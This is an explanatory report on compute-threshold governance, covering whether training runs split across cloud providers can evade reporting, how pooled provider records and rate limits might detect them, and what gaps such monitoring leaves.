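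The site does need new weights from time to time. Sending the full set takes about 11 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and the chips can keep using the old version meanwhile if the training method works with slightly outdated attempts. In the earlier example with ten attempts for each one used in training, generation accounted for 77% of the compute, so that share of the run could take place away from the cluster that updates the weights, over fairly ordinary connections.

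*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained in a decentralised way on chips around the world. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they point out that the cause might be a more general flaw in reinforcement learning methods rather than the decentralised training.

Reinforcement learning also has to start from a model that can already do something, so a developer would still need to do a large pre-training run or use weights that another company had published. Using published weights would leave a government with much less to look for, since the pre-training would have happened earlier and in somebody else's data centre.

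### Does splitting defeat a threshold?

The researchers who spoke to Transformer in 2025 thought that splitting a training run changed little for now, which Heim and Pilz put down mainly to how few companies had enough chips. According to the article, future models would probably need around ten times as much compute, making the necessary hardware harder to hide. Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Transformer added that companies would hardly go to such trouble to build giant data centres if splitting a run were cheap.

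The argument about the number of chips still holds, because low-communication training reduces the data that chips exchange but not the operations they perform. Volunteers are unlikely to supply enough computing power for a large run. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, gathered about 280,000 GPUs to simulate proteins and passed 10^18 operations per second. On paper, roughly 1,000 H100s can match that rate.

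The argument that new cables would reveal a split run now looks weaker. Google's 12-billion-parameter run used an amount of bandwidth that existing connections between data centres can more or less provide, according to Douillard. A much larger model would need more, but in Charles and colleagues' simulation a 405-billion-parameter model needed only 2 to 34 gigabits per second when exchanges took place every 100 steps.

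Building size is also less useful for detecting a run that is only just above a threshold. If a frontier run draws several gigawatts, even a tenth of it would fill a conspicuous data centre. But the 38,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP draw less than 50 megawatts before cooling, so a site with a quarter of them would draw about 12 megawatts.

In autumn 2024, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that splitting runs could undermine know-your-customer rules that use thresholds of this kind. Checking every cloud customer would be far too burdensome, so lawmakers exempt those who use less than a certain amount of compute. Anyone who wants to avoid the check then knows how small to keep each part of a run. Ball was thinking of less scrupulous developers, and did not expect OpenAI or other leading companies to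 do this. He also listed open questions, including whether a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chip. INTELLECT-1 and Decoupled DiLoCo have since shown that both are possible, at least for small models. His objection does not depend entirely on these advances, because a developer could always train in stages, one after another.

Kryś and colleagues reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They think low-communication training makes it much more feasible to evade a threshold by using several cloud providers in parallel, a form of what they and others call compute structuring, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. They expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead, because those companies can adopt any useful technique that decentralised projects invent. They still think export controls on chips are worthwhile. Rahman modelled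 training on hardware that falls below proposed reporting thresholds and found it feasible, though increasingly inefficient for larger runs.

How much a split hinders tracking depends on who has to report. If the law requires the developer to report the whole run, the developer must still do so when the run is split, although a false report is harder to catch. If the law requires each provider to check only customers above a threshold, a split can leave every provider with nothing to report, even when all of them are honest. A government could respond by having providers compare their records or by lowering the threshold, though a lower threshold would mean checking many more ordinary customers.

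## Would pooled records expose a split run?

If several providers pooled their records, they could add up each customer's usage and find split runs that no single provider would recognise. The addition is easy, but establishing that accounts at different companies belong to the same customer is harder, as is telling a split run from the ordinary work of a large developer that rents from several clouds at once.

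Seferis and Fist make the most detailed case that detection is feasible. Their method first classifies jobs using thresholds for total operations, speed and bandwidth, and then adds the jobs together.

### What the method assumes

Seferis and Fist begin with five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run a frontier training job.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, operations and network traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
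3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers can report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body.
5. A developer wants its model within a reasonable time, which they take to be 18 months at most.

The fourth is the real proposal. Seferis and Fist say providers do this only in part today. They say it would be technically easy, because a handful of companies already hold the data and could use customer identifiers instead of legal names. They expect the main difficulty to be getting countries to agree.

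The fifth assumption defines what counts as success. Seferis and Fist would be satisfied if a developer could avoid detection only by stretching a run over three years or more, because by then the leading models would have advanced and governments would have had time to react.

### Sorting the jobs and adding them up

The provider first asks the customer what a job is for. If the customer says it is for training, the provider classes the job as training without further tests. Otherwise the provider uses the thresholds to class it as training, potentially training or neither.

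The method then takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training, from every provider, and adds them up in three ways:

- **In sequence.** Jobs that ran one after another could be stages of a single run, so the method adds their operations together.
- **In parallel.** Jobs that ran at the same time could be parts of a single run, but only if they communicated. The method adds them together if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
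- **In combination.** A developer might train with two providers for a month and then move to two others, so the method also adds up mixtures of sequential and parallel jobs.

Each sum gives a total number of operations and an average speed. If either exceeds its threshold, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

| Threshold | When sorting jobs | When adding them up |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | About 10^24 FLOP | The legal threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP |
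| Operations per second | Low enough that a frontier run would take 3–4 years | The same |
| Bandwidth between servers | Typical of leading AI hardware | Not used |
| Data exchanged between jobs | Not used | Model size × number of updates, reduced by a few orders of magnitude |

For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full update is about 810 gigabytes, and a 90-day run has about 300,000 steps. Two sites training together would normally exchange a full update at every step, so each would send about 240 petabytes. The data threshold is a thousandth of that, or about 240 terabytes. Sites that exchanged full updates only once every 100 steps would each send about 2.4 petabytes, ten times the threshold.

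The published procedure adds up only a list of jobs that are running or that customers have booked. A developer could finish one stage of a run before booking the next, and the finished stage would drop out of the sum. To close this gap, providers would have to keep finished jobs on the list for at least as long as a run might last.

Like the sorting rule, the adding up has had no trial on real records, so Seferis and Fist have no error rates to report.

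### Three providers and one customer

Suppose a customer trains one model on 45,000 H100s, renting 15,000 from each of three providers for 90 days and running them at 40% of their 16-bit peak speed.

| | Each provider's records | Pooled records | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Operations per second | 5.9 × 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^19 | (see below) |

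A provider that looked only at total operations would have nothing to report, since its share of the run is less than half the threshold. Pooled records would expose the run if the three parts exchanged enough data for the method to add their operations together.

How soon pooled records exposed the run would depend on what the providers shared and how often. The three bookings, if pooled, would be enough to show before training began that the customer was about to pass 10^26 FLOP. If the providers shared only past usage, the total would cross the threshold on day 65. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose a slower system for enforcing US export controls. Cloud providers would calculate each customer's total FLOP and report it twice a year, so a 90-day run could start and finish between two reports.

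Avellar and Grunewald think their audits would probably need a platform for sharing information between providers, because customers could otherwise divide their work among them. They rate the audits' effectiveness as medium, meaning that a sophisticated customer could still evade them. This rating is their own judgement. They call the mechanism novel because no verification system uses it yet.

### What a speed limit does on its own

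Heim and colleagues recommend that providers track how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount of computation. If a customer splits a run in time, using one provider after another, a rate threshold could catch it within days, because the customer computes as fast at each provider as it would in an unsplit run.

Taking the middle of Seferis and Fist's range, suppose a government sets the limit so that 10^26 FLOP would take 3.5 years:

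**10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.5 years ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second**

At 40% utilisation, about 2,300 H100s reach this rate, as do about 14 of Nvidia's newer 72-chip racks, based on the speed Rahman lists for them. In the example, each provider rents the customer six and a half times the limit, so all three would notice without sharing records.

Some proposals would set the limit lower still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying international AI agreements, and three of them would require a licence or monitoring for computing above a certain speed. Two set that speed at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at peak speed. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets it at 16 H100s. It would apply this limit to any cluster, whoever was using it, and would also count the chips'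 memory.

A customer can stay below a rate threshold by splitting the run into more pieces or by training more slowly. The table shows how much protection different limits would give against a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP. The last column gives a deliberately extreme upper bound, calculated by dividing the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated the industry had delivered by late 2025 into blocks just large enough to reach the limit.

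| Time the limit would impose on a run of 10^26 FLOP | H100s that reach the limit at 40% utilisation | Providers needed to keep every part of a 90-day run below it | Most customers that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 2,300 | 15 | 6,500 |
| 18 months | 5,300 | 7 | 2,800 |
| 1 year | 8,000 | 5 | 1,900 |
| 90 days | 32,500 | 2 | 460 |

The right limit depends on how long a developer would be willing to wait. Seferis and Fist take their 18 months from a 2022 model by Epoch AI, which reasons that a very long run will lose to one that starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman gives the formula for the longest worthwhile run as

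**T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)**

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At recent rates, with these growing 1.37-fold, threefold and 3.5-fold a year, Rahman finds that *T* is only about 4.5 months. A government that trusted this result could choose the one-year limit and ignore everyone with fewer than 8,000 H100s.

But the formula applies to a developer who wants to keep up with the leaders. Somebody who only wants a model of a certain size, perhaps for a military purpose, can wait longer. The acceptable training time would also grow if regulation slowed everyone down, because a model would be less out of date when it was finished. Rahman calculates a limit of about two years under a strict international agreement.

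### What sharing still adds

Pooled records would reveal the slow runs that a rate threshold misses. If the customer in the example took 18 months to reach 10^26 FLOP, it would need only 5,300 H100s, or about 1,800 from each of the three providers. Its use at each provider would be below the 3.5-year limit, but the pooled records would show a total of more than twice that limit.

Sharing records would also help investigators decide whom to examine first. A provider that finds a customer with 15,000 chips does not know whether the customer has another 30,000 elsewhere. Pooling also makes records of data transfers more useful. One provider can see a large flow of data to another cloud company, and that company can work out which of its customers received it.

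Heim and colleagues also argue that splitting would be impractical because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would have to use more than ten providers to keep each part below it, and would struggle to find that many with enough free chips. This argument holds for a developer competing at the frontier, but not for a run slightly above the threshold. In the example, splitting the run across three providers kept each part below 10^26 FLOP, and two would have been enough.

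### Who else would be on the list?

Seferis and Fist's rate threshold would catch customers with about 2,300 H100s, less than a tenth of the chips that a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. At the prices Epoch AI assumes for 2024, those chips would cost about $60 million to $75 million to buy and much less to rent for a few months. Many companies that could not train a leading model can afford that.

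Providers do not publish how many customers of this size they have. The upper bound of 6,500 is far too high, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone were using 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but the true number could be in the hundreds. That number would also rise every year if the limit stayed fixed while chips became faster and more plentiful.

The sorting step would not shorten the list, because it counts any job above the rate threshold as at least potentially training, and the next step flags the customer for exceeding the same threshold. A company using 2,300 H100s to forecast the weather or run a chatbot would therefore be listed, whatever it had declared.

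Because the thresholds are so blunt, they are less vulnerable to disguised training runs than Rahman and Tajdari suggest. Rahman and Tajdari object that the method relies on every provider being able to classify its customers' jobs, and say that it collapses if customers can disguise training as other work. But a disguised run still has to perform its operations. The objection becomes serious once providers use a classifier to remove innocent customers from the list. With hundreds of names on the list, providers would almost have to use one, and a customer that fooled it would be removed along with those running chatbots and weather forecasts.

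Renting from several clouds is not a sign of wrongdoing either. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI also spreads its work over several providers. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as finding enough capacity and avoiding dependence on one supplier.

The pooled records of these companies would always exceed every threshold. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were more than 700 times the rate limit, and at 34% utilisation they could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A government couldn't use an alert to determine whether OpenAI was training a model or only serving its users, because either would trigger one.

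The government would do better to keep a separate list of known developers and compare their pooled compute with the runs they declare, though this could miss an undeclared run mixed in with a developer's other work. For other companies, an alert would at least identify one that officials might not have expected, and they could start by asking it what it was doing.

### Recognising the same customer twice

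The method adds up computing power by customer, so it depends on knowing which records belong to the same customer. If the three providers in the example each used their own customer numbers, the pool would contain three apparently unrelated customers with 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP each. The providers would need a common identifier, such as a tax number or company registration number, which Egan and Heim already propose that providers collect.

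A common identifier is enough to match the records of a company that uses its own name everywhere, but a company that rents through three subsidiaries has three registration numbers, and whoever runs the pool would have to connect them through their owners. Egan and Heim expect providers to detect one customer posing as several, and think providers probably do so already to stop people from getting around their terms of service. But a provider can compare only its own customers. Heim and colleagues list linking accounts to real people and companies as an unsolved problem, and warn that AI is making convincing fake documents easier to produce.

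Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial software that searches corporate filings for hidden connections between companies. They point out that its results depend on the underlying data, so it may miss a buyer with a complicated enough structure. The software is designed to screen customers before a sale, but a company can change hands afterwards, so the pool would need to repeat the search periodically.

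Matching by owner can also make separate runs look like one split run. Under the 25% ownership test, an investor with a quarter of the shares in three AI start-ups would be a beneficial owner of all three. If each start-up rented 15,000 H100s for its own model, grouping the pooled records by owner would give the same 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP as in the example. The lack of data passing between the start-ups would be the best evidence that their runs were separate.

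Traffic records could in principle be used to link jobs without knowing the customers' identities. Adding up any jobs that exchanged enough data, no matter whose names were on the accounts, could expose a parallel run split among three shell companies. This would do little to expose a run split in time, where the only exchange might be one transfer of a half-trained model. Providers would also have to share much more about all their customers' traffic, most of which would have nothing to do with training.

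### Are there fewer than ten providers?

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter was already close to failing in 2024. Heim and colleagues named nine of the largest operators that year: Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Oracle, Alibaba, Tencent and Google. Three are Chinese and would be unlikely to join a pool run by the US government. The list omitted specialist clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda.

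The assumption is more doubtful for the parts of a run than for the whole. A provider can host a third of a frontier model's training run with only a third of the chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, companies outside the five largest owners had more than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for nearly 300 blocks of 15,000. This is not a count of providers, because some of these companies don't rent out their chips and some own many blocks. Still, it is hard to believe that only nine companies could have hosted a third of the run in the example. The assumption is still reasonable for the very largest runs, which need hundreds of thousands of chips.

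Seferis and Fist say that the precise number is not significant, but it does affect how complete the pool can be. If one of the three providers stayed out, the other two providers' records would total 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold. The customer would still exceed the rate threshold at each of them, but a slower run could stay below both thresholds. A pool would therefore have to include many middle-sized clouds, and some of them might attract customers by refusing to join.

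### When the parts barely communicate

Seferis and Fist note that their method would miss a run whose parts could train almost independently, because it adds parallel jobs together only if they exchange data. A developer might do this with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised sections called experts. Seferis and Fist cite an experiment in which researchers trained the experts separately, then combined them with a final round of training, but they note that nobody had shown this to work at the scale of a leading model. They would be most worried if a developer could split a run into a hundred jobs, each a hundredth of the size, because each would also be far below the rate threshold.

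Seferis and Fist thought that less extreme ways of reducing communication would remain visible, because even after a thousandfold reduction the transfers would be large and regular. Size is the better argument, since Kryś and colleagues think a customer could probably disguise the timing. They also think that connecting the parts of a split run will be difficult unless providers share information. Low-communication training has improved since the experiments that Seferis and Fist discuss, which used models of up to a billion parameters. As developers compress their updates further, providers would have to keep lowering the data threshold, and more backups and copied datasets would exceed it.

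A pool could avoid the problem by ignoring the traffic and adding up everything a customer uses, as Avellar and Grunewald's audits would do for each provider. The data condition is meant to keep unrelated jobs from being counted together, so removing it would put more ordinary companies on the list. That might be acceptable when the parts are small, because a company that rents a few hundred chips from each of a hundred providers is behaving strangely enough to justify asking why. The pool would still have to recognise that those rentals belong to one company.

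Seferis and Fist suggest that governments follow research on decentralised training closely, and that proofs from the hardware may become necessary if the parts of a run no longer need to communicate. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) outlines one version, in which the hardware would log the operations that produced a result. The log would also record the size of any data entering the cluster from outside, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does. A half-trained model from another provider would therefore leave a trace, even if the developer claimed that the two runs were unrelated. The log would take up about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources, but manufacturers would first have to build chips that could keep it securely.

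## What would this monitoring miss?

Even a complete pool of cloud records would cover only rented compute, and only in countries whose governments can make providers take part. Several leading developers train on chips they own, and others could rent from a provider outside those countries. A dangerous model might also need too little training compute to attract attention.

### Developers that own their chips

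Google, Meta and xAI own most of the hardware they train on. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used | 90% interval | Who owns most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud providers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
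| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud providers |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | xAI |

The three developers that own their hardware account for 52% of the total. If the errors in every estimate pushed this share in the same direction, it could be as low as 36% or as high as 70%. These figures cover research and serving as well as training. If all five developers divide their compute among these uses in similar proportions, roughly half of American frontier training happens without an outside provider.

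Developers are also changing how much of their compute they own and how much they rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Meta began signing large cloud deals in late 2025, and that xAI has agreed to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic. Both changes would bring more training into providers' records. But it also reports that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026 and that OpenAI is interested in owning compute. A government that relied on cloud contracts could therefore gradually lose sight of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers most visible through those contracts.

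Heim and colleagues propose treating a company's internal use of chips like a customer's. Google's data-centre division, for example, would record which team used which chips, for how long and for what purpose, and would report DeepMind's large jobs as it would a customer's. An inspector could check these records against Google's chip purchases, because the compute reported for DeepMind, cloud customers, search, advertising and idle machines should add up to the total capacity of the chips Google owns.

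An outsider could not do this sum accurately enough. Epoch's estimate for DeepMind alone has an interval 1.5 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for about forty of the 38,000-chip clusters in the earlier example. An auditor with the company's own records would get much closer, but the chips it missed could be enough for a large run. If a company with a million H100s could account for 99% of them, the other 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in just under a year.

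Still, this is the easiest gap to tolerate, because the government already knows who these companies are and only has to check what they declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both owners and users of large clusters declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors could check the declarations with power sensors, which would take some development, or by interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which could start much sooner. How well the interviews and whistleblower protections worked would depend on how many employees knew about a hidden run and how loyal they were.

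### Renting abroad

In late 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on customers who use restricted chips through the cloud. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) replied that the export controls of the time did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. Members of Congress have since introduced bills to close this gap.

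Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had 50,000 chips unaccounted for, and shipping them to China would have broken the export rules. But under the rules that Heim and Egan described, a Chinese company could have used Megaspeed's other 86,000 chips over the internet, and an inspector counting machines in the data centre would have found none missing.

This is hard to measure because Epoch AI's ownership figures credit rented chips to the cloud company, and its *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far. Neither would show a Chinese developer renting in Malaysia. The amount of hardware outside the United States and China gives a rough upper limit. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 75% of the listed systems' performance was in the United States and 15% in China, leaving 10% elsewhere. Epoch's later estimate, from customs and production data, leaves 18%. Epoch thinks 16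 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, so 10% to 18% would be 1.6 to 2.9 million, enough for 40 to 75 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

Most of that capacity presumably serves other customers, and some of it belongs to American companies, which the US government could require to keep records wherever the data centres are. The monitoring would miss the part in foreign-owned data centres abroad. On the other hand, the limit leaves out Chinese customers who rent from data centres in the United States.

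Heim and Egan recommended that American cloud providers refuse large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List but let other customers, including Chinese ones, rent under observation. A government has little control over exported chips, whereas a provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They warned that if the United States acted alone and too strictly, customers would go to less regulated countries, and American providers might transfer their overseas data centres to foreign companies to escape the rules.

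Another proposal is for American providers to report every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small rentals from China might mean that somebody is splitting a training run, or that Chinese companies are moving their smaller jobs abroad to free chips at home for training. Looking for large runs in the cloud would miss the second strategy, because the rented chips would never be part of one.

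### What an international arrangement would need

Heim and Egan suggest that a US-led scheme start with countries that have many data centres, naming the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join, though Heim and Egan think the scheme would work better with goodwill. The threat would be less effective against China, which makes some of its own chips and already faces restrictions on buying American ones.

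Baker and colleagues consider the harder case of rival states that want to limit AI development but do not trust each other. They divide the job of an inspector into four tasks:

1. Check that declared work is what its owner says it is.
2. Check that the declared work complies with the agreed rules.
3. Check that declared clusters are not doing undeclared work as well.
4. Check that there are no undeclared clusters.

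A state that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors did worst. If, for example, they would catch 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden clusters, the state would build a hidden cluster and face a 30% chance of being caught. Cloud providers' records help mainly with the first and third tasks. Better records would not raise that 30%, because a hidden cluster has no cooperative provider to supply them.

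The working paper proposes six ways to do all four tasks: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues call them largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the formula used earlier for random chip inspections gives an 88% chance that at least one would succeed. But Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to be able to get around the three technical methods until there has been substantial further research. With only the three methods that rely on people, the chance would be 66%. These percentages are illustrative, and independence is a generous assumption, since a government that frightened its engineers into silence would defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

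An agreement would also need every country with large clusters to take part, because an outsider could misuse its own chips or rent them to a member that wanted to cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries. Their suggestion depends on the chip supply staying as concentrated as it is now.

If inspectors found a forbidden run in a rented data centre, they would have to decide whether to blame the customer, the provider or a government. Baker and colleagues would make providers and host governments responsible for reporting violations, because these parties are better placed than an international inspector to notice them. Failure to report could then be a sign of complicity. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest first asking for an explanation, then demanding more intrusive checks, and only later a temporary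 shutdown of the cluster.

Secrecy would be another obstacle, because the declarations would have to include model weights and training code. The proposed solution is to run the tests on hardware that both sides have secured and release only a small amount of information, such as whether a model passed. A government could get much of what it wanted to know about domestic training runs from a provider's billing records, but rival governments would not accept each other's billing records as proof.

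### Does training compute measure risk?

Monitoring large training runs is based on the assumption that they are worth finding. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) disputes this. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number of operations to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Governments had not explained why they chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and no model in use when she wrote had reached the higher one.

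Her main evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes much of the improvement to better data and training methods. She also reviews attempts to predict which abilities appear at which scale and finds that they have a poor record, which would make it hard to set the threshold correctly even once.

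The examples weaken the case for compute thresholds less than they seem to, because they compare models by parameters, while the thresholds count operations. By the parameter formula, a model with a twentieth of another's parameters, trained on ten times as much text, uses half as much training compute. The examples do show that an old, inefficient model can use more compute than a better new one.

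Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, accept much of this. In their account, more compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capable models tend to be riskier. None of these three links is perfect, so compute is only "a very crude proxy" for risk. They defend using it as an initial filter. A model above the threshold would face tests of what it can do, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed.

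Supporters of compute thresholds prefer compute to other measures for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, an outsider can check it without reading any secrets, and a company can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. It also rises with cost, so rules based on it don't affect small companies. Hooker would replace it with an index combining several measures of risk, but a government can't test a model before it exists, and a cloud provider can't test one it isn't allowed to examine. Providers can count operations, so a monitoring scheme based on their records more or less has to use compute, even if it is a flawed measure.

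When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, a harmless model that crosses it causes little trouble, because its developer runs some tests and carries on. But if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nothing later in the process would catch it. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could present significant risks, and they leave these partly to other laws. The strength of their defence therefore depends on how often the most capable models fall below the threshold.

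A rule requiring reports of training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not have covered GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, if the Epoch estimate that Rahman cites is right. That estimate is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model released 29 months after GPT-4 should have taken about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, about nine times as much as the estimate for GPT-5. When GPT-4 was the leading model, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, but GPT-5 fits that pattern badly.

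This supports Hooker's claim that nobody can predict where the compute threshold should be. It is weaker evidence against having a threshold at all, since GPT-5's training compute was still more than six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### A line that has to move in both directions

A government could keep adjusting the threshold, but it would have good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. As chips become cheaper, more companies can afford a run of any given size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A regulator would raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable.

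Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as estimates cited by Seferis and Fist suggest, a model that took 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 1.2 × 10^24 in four. Over those four years, the cluster needed to train it in 90 days would shrink from 38,000 H100s to about 470. Dean Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional in 2024, pointed to a faster change, with 8-billion-parameter models matching GPT-4 on important benchmarks eighteen months after its release. However, a small model can match a large one on benchmarks without being as good at everything else.

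Neither of the obvious automatic adjustments to the threshold solves the problem. Hooker proposes setting it each year at a percentile of the models released, so that regulators would always examine the most extreme ones. The final version of California's vetoed bill SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and a training cost of $100 million, which in effect raises the threshold as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years, or about 1.4-fold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from algorithms, $100 million would buy the equivalent of about four times as much training each year as the year before. Both adjustments keep the number of regulated companies down, but a model with an ability that worried the government in one year could be exempt a few years later.

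The most convincing answer to this is Baker and colleagues' proposal to give monitoring a more modest goal. They think it is probably impossible to prevent people indefinitely from reaching a particular level of ability. Governments could instead monitor the largest runs to learn what the newest models can do before many others can copy them, and use that time to prepare defences. On the threefold estimate, the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold in about two years. The time available might be shorter in practice, because once a developer publishes its weights, others can use the model without training their own.

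### Compute used after the main run

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, usually took about 1% as much compute, and the largest ordinary case they knew of took 14%. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Someone could therefore take a published model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, use another 1% of that compute to improve it, and at the low end of that range get the equivalent of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The extra 2 × 10^23 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a week.

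The 1% figure is probably a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which produces many attempts that are then discarded. A provider that counts chip-hours would include this work in a customer's total, so hardware records cover it better than a legal definition that stops at pre-training. The records would not help if one company did the pre-training and another did the rest.

Users can also devote more compute to each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In one set of results that the paper reproduces, performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in compute per answer.

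Suppose a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B normally writes 1,000 tokens per answer, which takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. If it used 10,000 times as much compute, a hundred H100s running at 34% of their peak speed would finish one answer in about four minutes. Those chips would fall below every proposed cloud threshold for training. According to the paper, though, a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the compute. Including this kind of use in a threshold would be awkward, because whether a model counted would depend on what each user did with it.

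Ansari also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Training the small model may take a fraction of the compute and never reach a threshold, although someone must train the larger model first.

### Watching large deployments

A government could also monitor the chips that run finished models. A cloud provider could then report any customer using tens of thousands of chips, without having to determine whether the customer is training a model or running one.

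Most large deployments are public products, which can be found without telemetry. As exceptions, Baker and colleagues mention disinformation operations, cyberattacks and unsafe research inside a company, none of which an inspector could discover by trying out the company's website. Their scheme would cover any use of thousands of chips over several months, whether for training or running a model.

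Heim and Koessler suggest using the number of users as a second measure alongside training compute, so that regulators also catch the most widely used models. The EU already takes a similar approach to websites, with extra duties for platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But users can be counted only after a model's release, and the count would miss a company running thousands of copies of a model for itself. Chip-hours would at least show that someone was running a very large workload.

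This monitoring could miss deployments that are powerful without being large. A customer with 2,300 H100s would reach Seferis and Fist's strict rate threshold at 40% utilisation. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the customer might achieve only 5%. It could still run about 2,800 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model at once, each producing 50 tokens per second, while computing at an eighth of the rate that would trigger an inspection. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. They think security features in the chips or devices on the network might one day keep track of every copy, but a cloud provider's billing records could not.

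## What does the law require today?

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires cloud providers to report every large training run on their hardware. The EU and California place duties on the developers of very large models, and New York soon will. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to check whether they are serving companies from China and other embargoed countries. Under President Biden, the US government ordered or proposed rules much closer to the monitoring described so far, but almost nothing remains of them.

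### American rules that did not last

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set separate duties for developers and for owners of hardware. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. This second duty covered cloud providers only as owners and did not require them to report who was using the cluster.

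The order's definition of a cluster counted only machines in a single data centre connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. Two buildings with 60,000 H100s each would both have been exempt, although together they would have exceeded the limit.

In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required US cloud infrastructure (IaaS) providers to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had to report it within 15 days. The proposal was the closest the government came to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had suggested. But American customers would have had to show only that they were American. Each provider would also have reported only its own transactions, so a foreign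 developer that split a run between three providers might have triggered no report.

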